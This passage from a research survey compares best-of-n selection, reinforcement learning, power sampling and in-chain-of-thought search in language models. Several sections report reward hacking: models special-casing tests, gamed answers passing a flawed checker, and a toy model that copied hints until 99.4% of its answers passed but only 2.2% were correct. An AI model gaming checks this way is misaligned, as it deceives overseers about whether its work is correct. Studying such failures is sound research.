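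Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the true score first rose and then fell as optimization against the reward model continued. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary best-of-n and proposes lowering the scores of atypical candidates, which it identifies using a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. With that correction, results kept improving as $n$ increased. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking but, according to the paper, may be too conservative in practice.

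In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the base model is supposed to protect against errors in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites a result showing that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. A policy can then collect a lot of false reward from a few vastly overrated responses while staying close to the base model on average.

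A pass/fail check avoids that failure because no answer can score higher than a pass. It does not protect against errors in the check itself.

### How real training departs from the formula

The exponential formula describes the best possible policy, but a real training run produces whatever policy a particular network learns from a finite number of samples. The penalty may also be very weak. Taken literally, DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero multiplies the odds of a pass by $e^{1000}$, and Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods drop the penalty.

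Without the penalty, as Dymetman points out, every policy that always passes scores equally well on the training objective, whatever its mix of answers. Dymetman also shows why a weak penalty may not help. In a toy model with 27 possible sequences, 9 of them valid, the policy was too simple to match the filtered model's distribution over the nine, but it could easily learn to always write one of them. As the penalty weakened, the policy concentrated on a single valid sequence, which had 97% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$. Large networks are far less limited, so the toy model shows how this can happen but not how strong the effect is in practice.

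Finite sampling can also change the odds among passing answers. Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, argue that a correct response that never appears in a training batch loses probability to those that do. They tracked Qwen-2.5-7B's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems over 300 steps of GRPO. The most likely solutions to each problem became about 1.6 times as probable, while the least likely correct ones fell to roughly 0.3 times their original probability. Yet the trained policy's overall accuracy was 74.7%, and a search using an untrained model, 16 samples and a learned verifier reached 74.6%, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that two distributions match.

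The share of gamed answers can drift in the same way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, identify two forces that can make it grow:

- Gamed answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so a larger share strengthens its own growth.
- Updates change weights that all responses have in common. A change that favours correct answers over failures may favour gamed answers even more.

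The second force can also reduce gaming. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the initial passes were gamed, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct and copied answers, along with some failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the starting model had reproduced its training mixture, about half of the answers accepted under best-of-n would have been correct. The result shows that training can depart far from best-of-n,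 but they designed the task to encourage copying, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

Training can also reach answers that best-of-n cannot. Drawing $n$ samples makes a response at most $n$ times as likely, so best-of-16 raises the chance of a one-in-a-million answer to at most 16 in a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a related limit on the KL divergence from the base model, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. In training, each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed, so an answer that is sampled and rewarded once becomes more likely to be sampled and reinforced again.

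### What remains when the tests change

Even where the two methods agree exactly, only training stores its result in the weights. The 10% problem illustrates the consequences:

| Method | Real solutions | Special-cased programs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 8% | 2% |
| Best-of-16 with the original tests | 65.2% | 16.3% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 65.2% | 16.3% |
| Best-of-16 with no tests | 8% | 2% |
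| Best-of-16 with tests that catch special-casing | 73.7% | 0.6% |

Without tests, best-of-16 has no basis for choosing among its samples, so it performs like the base model. Better tests immediately remove almost all of its special-casing. The trained model still produces real solutions 65.2% of the time without tests, which is the main advantage of training. But it also keeps special-casing at the same rate, and better tests change that only if someone uses them to retrain the model or filter its answers.

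The trained model's row applies when the user's prompt resembles those in training. If the model is shown no tests, it might still write code that handles only the examples in the request, depending on how the habit generalizes.

Generalization is the other large difference. Best-of-n on one problem has no effect on the next, while a training update made for one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on a single example recovered most of the gain usually attributed to training on thousands. One example cannot have taught the solutions to all the other problems, so training must have strengthened something more general. A habit of checking intermediate results could spread this way. So could a habit of special-casing tests, which developers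 have observed in released models and which can persist after the tests that rewarded it are gone.

### Seeking the effect of training by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning mainly makes responses the base model already favours more probable, a sampler might achieve much the same without training or a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea with the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales:

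$$\pi_\alpha(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{base}}(o' \mid q)^{\alpha}}$$

Likely responses gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. This differs from lowering the temperature, which applies the power to each next-token distribution separately. Suppose a model writes two-token sequences with probabilities $p(ab) = 0.45$ and $p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.275$, and let $\alpha = 2$.

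| Sequence | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45% | 57.2% | 40.1% |
| ba | 27.5% | 21.4% | 30.0% |
| bb | 27.5% | 21.4% | 30.0% |

The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete sequences, 0.45 for ab and 0.275 for each of the two that start with b, so it favours ab. Low temperature begins by squaring the probabilities of the first token, 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, so it favours b. Low temperature can therefore favour a token that starts several less likely sequences over one that starts the likeliest sequence.

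Computing the power distribution directly would mean adding up every possible response, so Karan and Du sample from it approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of text, picks a random position in what it has written so far, and generates a new version from there on. It replaces the old text $o$ with the new text $o'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o' \mid q)^{\alpha}\; g(o \mid o')}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)^{\alpha}\; g(o' \mid o)}\right\}$$

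where $g$ is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. The $g$ terms correct for the fact that some texts come up as proposals more often. After ten such attempts the program adds the next block. This is inference-time search, with the base model's own probabilities as the standard of evaluation.

With $\alpha = 4$, Karan and Du compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science), with one final answer per question:

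| Base model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

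Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which GRPO had not trained these models on. On MATH500 it generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But low temperature alone recovered two-thirds of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, so only the rest of power sampling's gain can be attributed to the sampler. The programming baseline is also uncertain. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval without any sharpening, nearly double Karan and Du's figure, and 76.2% with Karan and Du's sampler, which reduces the gain from 29 points to 12.

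Power sampling also has a counterpart in training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that if the reward is the logarithm of the base model's probability for a response, the exponential formula becomes the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Karan and Du's $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$. Tomihari and Sato also trained models on the output of a power sampler, so that training again stored the results of a search in a policy. These models could match or exceed the sampler with much less computation per answer.

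Power sampling doesn't use tests, so it does not reward special-casing as such, but it does change the proportions among passing answers. Suppose the 8% of real solutions are eight different programs with a probability of 1% each, and the special-cased 2% is always the same program. Squaring the probabilities raises that program's share of the passes from a fifth to a third, and $\alpha = 4$ raises it to two-thirds. Power sampling therefore favours answers that the base model writes in nearly the same words every time, whether or not they are right.

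Later samplers are much faster. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) use short trial continuations to estimate how promising each next token is, and cut the delay more than tenfold. Azizi and colleagues develop many candidates in parallel and regularly replace weak ones with copies of strong ones. On MATH500, their method was about as accurate as the original sampler, but it took only 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while the original took 28 times as long.

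Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these programs samples from the power distribution. In one run of the parallel method with 64 candidates, the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings. A simple form of best-of-n, which periodically kept the partial responses with the highest base-model probability, largely reproduced the gains. This evidence suggests that power sampling is mostly a search for text to which the base model assigns high probability. Power sampling approached GRPO on MATH500, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) found no consistent gain from it on the harder AIME problems, where reinforcement learning did help.

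## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

On harder problems, reinforcement learning adds something that power sampling does not, and researchers disagree about what it is. Some argue that training mainly sharpens the base model, raising the probability of good responses it could already produce. Others argue that training creates abilities the base model lacked. The answer affects how much selection happens before a developer releases the model. If the trained model does as well with one attempt as the base model does with the best of four, the selection among four attempts has in effect been done during training.

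### Pass@k and crossovers

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. It equals the pass rate of best-of-$k$ with a perfect checker, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $p$. In practice, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them include a success:

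$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over all the problems in a benchmark.

A trained model usually leads at $k=1$, but the base model's success rate rises faster as $k$ increases and may overtake it. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each 10% of the time. Training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero.

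| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |

The curves cross at the seventh attempt. A crossover like this means that training made some problems much harder for the model to solve, and that these losses outweigh any gains when the model gets many attempts. Because the curves are averages, the trained model may still solve a few problems that the base model cannot.

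If training followed the exponential formula, sharpening alone would not produce a crossover. The formula raises the pass rate on every problem the base model ever solves, so the trained model would stay ahead at every $k$. A crossover therefore indicates either that training departed from the formula or that what the model learned generalized poorly to some test problems.

### Evidence that training narrows what a model can solve

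Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On every benchmark they tried, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base model also assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that they did not originate in training. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

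A model can also score well at large $k$ by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among AIME problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 5 out of 6, leaving aside one ambiguous case. The trained model had one for 4 out of 6. The samples are tiny, but they give no sign that the base model's coverage came from luck.

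Base models train on a great deal of mathematics and code, so they might be unusually well prepared for those subjects. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines agent tasks, where a model has to call tools and react to the results. It compares 14 base models with their developers' post-trained versions on three benchmarks. BFCL and ACEBench test tool use, and in WebShop the model must buy a specified product from a simulated shop. These benchmarks check the state that the model's actions produce, so a lucky final answer gets no credit. The base models were given a simple harness, consisting of a prompt and parser that let them call tools but contained no solved examples.

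With 128 attempts per task on WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of tasks, against 56% for its post-trained version. The reason is visible in how often each model solved each task:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model more consistent, turning some unreliable successes into certain ones and others into certain failures. The change was larger in bigger models. On WebShop, the 31B base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the smallest Gemma 4 base model had still not overtaken its own after 128.

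Oh and colleagues summarize the effect in a number they call the Sharpening Tax. For a budget of $K$ attempts, they first calculate how much a model gains from retrying:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

where $m$ is the average of the pass@k values for every smaller number of attempts, from 1 to $K-1$. The tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax does not always mean that the post-trained model solves fewer tasks, because the tax also rises when a model reaches the same successes after fewer retries.

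For reasoning models, the main weakness of this comparison is that Oh and colleagues switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before acting. They did so because their budget counted attempts, and a thinking model uses far more computation on each one. In a smaller test of two models on BFCL, thinking improved both accuracy and coverage, but the base models still caught up at large $k$. This partly addresses the weakness, but the test covered only one of the three benchmarks. The developers also do not fully disclose how they trained the models, which may have involved both imitation and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions.

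In the same work, Oh and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training recipes by running a controlled experiment. They trained a 7B model, which its developer had already post-trained, on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training with PPO raised the model's single-attempt success from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its success over 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made sampling during training more random on hard puzzles and less random on easy ones, single-attempt success was 61.1% and success over 128 attempts was 69.7%. Much of the drop over 128 attempts therefore came from how the training run sampled its attempts, and could be avoided.

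### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve but not what changed in its responses. Zhang and colleagues studied those changes by altering a base model's text during generation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, with no prior imitation stage, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

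The main experiment ran the base model and the trained model on the same text and compared each model's most probable token at every step. If the two tokens differed, the program inserted the trained model's token; otherwise, the base model sampled the next token as usual. The program inserted tokens at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%).

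| What the program did to the base model | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Started every response with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, then the base model's own top token wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models differed | 18.4% |
| For comparison: the trained model alone | 19.3% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating at once. "Alright" probably triggers a more careful style of working that the base model had already learned from its training text. Later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 points beyond the effect of the opening. Most of that benefit came from the trained model's particular choice of tokens, since always choosing the base model's most likely token at the same places added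 only 1.5 points.

Power sampling, which favours complete responses that are probable under the base model, recovered none of the gain beyond greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding. Under the limit of 8,192 tokens, 22.4% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling. Even on the easier MATH-500, it recovered only 17.7% of the gain for this model, much less than Karan and Du's results with older models would suggest. In this test, the base model's most probable responses were not the ones that solved hard problems, though a longer limit or different settings might help.

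The altered responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% still amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each. In the 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the substitutions that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Words that mark a pause or an opening, such as "Wait" and "Alright", made up about 2%.

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. A pause helps when there is something to check, but it can disrupt a calculation that was going well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

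These results show that the base model can write most of a successful deliberation itself but tends to choose the wrong token at certain points. Training changes its preferences at those points, and every later token then depends on the new text. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses, from 3,248 tokens to almost the trained model's 6,504. A preference stored in the weights can therefore change thousands of later tokens that training never specified. The experiment does not show how the trained network arrives at each preference. "Wait", for example, could be a habitual response to a familiar pattern or a response to an actual mistake.

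With more attempts, the trained model's advantage disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With four attempts and a perfect checker to choose among them, the base model does about as well as the trained model does with one attempt. By that measure, training at this scale was equivalent to a modest amount of selection among responses.

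The last column complicates the case for sharpening. At 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model, though its lead over the plain base model was within the margin of error. Choosing between whole responses from the two models did not have this effect. The trained model's token choices therefore help on more problems than its own pass@k suggests, and the gain in accuracy can be separated from the loss of variety.

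### How a rare habit becomes the usual one

*How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why responses grow longer, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The model receives a row of numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and must give their product. With 50 numbers, this is very hard for a network to learn to do in one step, because changing any single number changes the answer. Learning to multiply one number at a time is easy, because each running product depends only on the previous product and the next number.

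In the training text, a fraction $p$ of examples include all the running products and the rest give only the answer. A model trained to predict this text learns to write out the products, but does so only with probability $p$. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore $p + (1-p)/2$, or 62.5% if $p$ is a quarter.

Now keep only the correct responses and train on those. All the long responses survive but only half of the short ones, so the share of long responses becomes

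$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a long response, $p/(1-p)$, double in every round. Starting from 5%, their share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%. The reward has no term for length, and long responses become more common because they are correct more often.

Under greedy decoding, the change is sudden. The model's first token is the first number in the row, which starts a long response and is also the answer in half of the short ones. The model then continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, so continuing is more likely only when $p$ exceeds a third. When $p$ passes that threshold, the model switches from always stopping early, with accuracy no better than chance, to always writing out the running products and getting the right answer. In the example that starts from 5%, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% within four rounds.

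Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model and observed the same pattern in transformers, where training on millions more examples of text prediction had not helped. They also trained a Llama model on grade-school problems in which only 5% of the solutions showed their working. Reinforcement learning quickly made it as accurate as a model trained only on solutions that showed their working. It then continued to improve, and its responses began to differ from the examples, perhaps because it was drawing on its pre-training.

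The parity model is a clear case of sharpening, since the long method was in the training text from the beginning. It also shows a limit of pass@k, because a model that only guessed the answer would have a pass@10 of 99.9% without being able to multiply the numbers. Training turned a model that usually guessed into one that reliably calculates, but pass@10 would show almost no improvement.

### Sharper steps and new skills

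Sharpening can also produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If sharpening raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability of solving the problem rises to 16.8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this calculation to argue that training does create new capabilities. They invented four algebraic systems, one of them based on a Rubik's Cube, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. However, the Llama and Gemma models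 got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

Whether the five-step problem counts as a new skill depends on how many attempts are allowed. With a 0.24% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 27% in 128 attempts and 91% in 1,000. But the gap between the models grows very quickly with the number of steps. At 20 steps, a model that is right 30% of the time per step would succeed about three times in 100 billion attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time per step would succeed in more than a third of its attempts. No feasible amount of sampling from the first model would match the second. The argument for new skills is therefore strongest for long chains of thought, because they contain many steps.

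Chaining one kind of operation is a fairly easy form of combination, and results are less consistent when a problem requires combining different skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately became good at both but usually failed on problems that needed them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after practice on problems with two linked parts, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills might not be enough for combining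 them.

The models may also need some starting examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part solutions to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen two-part examples beforehand. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

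Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, by drawing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and with tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled with certain lopsided shapes. These results fit a model that reuses parts of earlier solutions in new arrangements, and are hard to explain as recall of complete solutions.

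### When coverage grows

The model that reinforcement learning starts from may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1B model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. In the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, and success within 32 attempts also rose. When they first trained the model to imitate written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but slightly lowered success within 32. They conclude that sharpening results from the imitation stage.

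That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used no imitation stage, and their trained model was still 8 points ahead of the base model at 16 attempts but had lost its whole lead by 256. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, so the base model could still overtake their trained model with more. Some of their runs from the earliest versions also failed to improve, and they reported the ones that worked. Their experiment does show that reinforcement learning can increase the range of problems a weak model solves within a practical number of attempts.

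Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing at 256 attempts either. They examined 13 versions of a 1B OLMo model saved during reinforcement learning. Between the first and the last, single-attempt accuracy on grade-school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The gain in coverage is about three of the 128 problems tested, and the first version had already had 200 steps of training, so this is weak evidence that coverage grows. It is still a reasonable counterexample to the idea that coverage always shrinks.

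They also planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal activity. For one type of mistake, the classifiers scored between about 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores showed no trend across the 13 versions, and results for two other types were similarly flat. In this small model, the error signal was present early and training did not strengthen it. If the same holds for larger models, better checking after training would come from acting on such signals more often rather than from detecting more errors.

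### What each reading implies about search

If sharpening is the main effect, training has already done selection that a search over the base model's responses could have done, and the released model largely applies the result. The trained model should then gain less from repeated attempts than the base model does, because training has removed much of the variation that best-of-n needs. Oh and colleagues found this smaller gain on agent tasks. A developer could also expect to find most of the trained model's strategies, including the unwanted ones, in a large enough sample from the base model.

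If training builds new skills out of simpler ones, sampling from the base model is a much poorer guide to what the trained model can do. A 20-step strategy might never appear in the samples even though each of its steps does. But the trained model still may not be searching when it is used, because a model can carry out 20 reliable steps in order without comparing alternatives, as in long multiplication.

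The evidence suggests that sharpening is the larger effect in short training runs on small models, and that new combinations appear when the training problems require them. It is less informative about the strongest models. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Zhang and colleagues used a model from step 460, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Many small improvements to individual reasoning steps also matter more as solutions get longer.

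Pass@k also doesn't show where the selection takes place, because it counts a whole chain of thought as one attempt. The trained model in the AIME experiment did as well with one response as its base model with four, but its responses were twice as long. Training may have taught it to choose a better approach from the start, or to try several approaches within one response and keep the one that works.

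## Whether a single chain of thought carries out a search

A model that tries several approaches within one response and keeps the one its checks favour is searching, in the sense defined earlier. The argument that reasoning models do this has four premises:

1. The model considers several candidates.
2. It evaluates them.
3. The evaluation decides which candidate it keeps.
4. It does better when it writes more tokens.

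The first three premises would be enough on their own. The fourth is only supporting evidence, as the example of long multiplication showed. Anyone can look for candidates and evaluations by reading a chain of thought, but text can look like an evaluation without affecting the answer, so most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### Candidates and checks in the text

Suppose a Countdown player has to make 36 from 3, 5, 7 and 25, using each number once. A reasoning model might write something like this invented chain of thought:

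| Text | Role in a search |
|---|---|
| 25 + 7 + 5 − 3 = 34. | Proposal |
| That's 2 short. | Check and rejection |
| 25 + 7 × 3 − 5 = 41. | Proposal |
| Too high. | Check and rejection |
| 36 is 18 × 2, so I need an 18 and a 2. | Change of approach, working back from the target |
| 25 − 7 = 18 and 5 − 3 = 2. | Proposal |
| 18 × 2 = 36, and I've used each number once. | Check and acceptance |

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, name four habits that make a chain of thought resemble a search: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that is failing), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps), and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the starting point).

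A language model can learn to carry out a search like this in text. Before o1 appeared, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 Countdown searches that simple programs had written out as text, dead ends included. Only about 57% of those searches reached the target. A second network learned from 500,000 correct solutions with no wrong turns. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the other. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve. The experiment does not show that a model trained mainly on web pages and rewards also searches in this way.

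Outcome-based reinforcement learning seems to strengthen habits such as checking and backtracking where a model already has them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3B parameters, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen often checked and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples that displayed the habits, it matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%.

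The placeholder result suggests the content of the reasoning matters, because extra length alone did not help. The wrong-answer result suggests Llama learned a way of working through problems, as the examples contained no correct solutions to copy. Both results fit the view that training installs habits and that searching is one of them.

Later in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments like "too high" and tried combinations until it found the right one. It must still have recognized the right one, so a chain of thought can involve evaluation without written checks. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason in internal states instead of words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, one such model favoured an answer for at least three steps and then settled on a different one. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was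 the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model seems to have been correcting first guesses based on superficial similarity.

If backtracking were decoration, the amount that helps should not depend much on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found that it does. They trained models on worked examples with a fixed number of wrong turns, followed by reinforcement learning. These are the results for a 7B Qwen model:

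| Wrong turns per example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

Arc 1D, in which a few standard transformations solve most puzzles, needed no backtracking. Sudoku needed the most because it has far more possibilities to explore. The exact numbers are unreliable, since a 3B model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five wrong turns and zero with one or ten. The examples are also a problem, because Cai and colleagues built them by inserting detours into known solutions, so a model could imitate them by staging unnecessary mistakes.

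A model that does search in its chain of thought may still search poorly. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) converted models' reasoning about Go problems into search trees. In each problem, the model had to find the move that decides whether a group of stones lives or dies. Most models distributed their effort more like plain Monte Carlo tree search than like KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of easy problems when it could choose from four moves, but only 19% of hard problems when it had to find the candidate moves itself.

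The stronger models did better partly because they proposed the right move earlier. Their first guesses were better, and in AlphaZero the policy network supplies such guesses before any search begins. So optimization during training can produce better search inside a chain of thought.

### Whether the checking decides the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, offer the most direct evidence against the third premise. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked each point where a response reached a possible final answer. They called everything after the first such answer "reflection". Over 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

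This is strong evidence that most rechecking of finished answers changes nothing, but weaker evidence against search as a whole. A check that usually approves an answer can still be a real check if the answer is usually right, and when 80% of first answers are correct, even perfect reflection could add only 20 percentage points. More importantly, Kang and colleagues counted reflection only from the first complete answer and classed everything before it as forward reasoning. If a model drops two bad approaches to a geometry problem before it reaches any number, that search is classed as forward reasoning, which took up a larger share of the response on harder problems.

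Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary chat models on reasoning text cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on text with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on text with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection for only 0.3. The models had learned from longer reasoning text to reach the right answer sooner, which is close to what amortization means.

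Altering a chain of thought can show whether the model uses it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. They used another language model to extract the moves considered in each chain of thought, producing 9,696 search trees from 14 models. For three of the models, they then removed parts of the reasoning and had the model choose a move again.

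| Text removed | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The closing decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The closing decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| The closing decision and the longest discussion of a different move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
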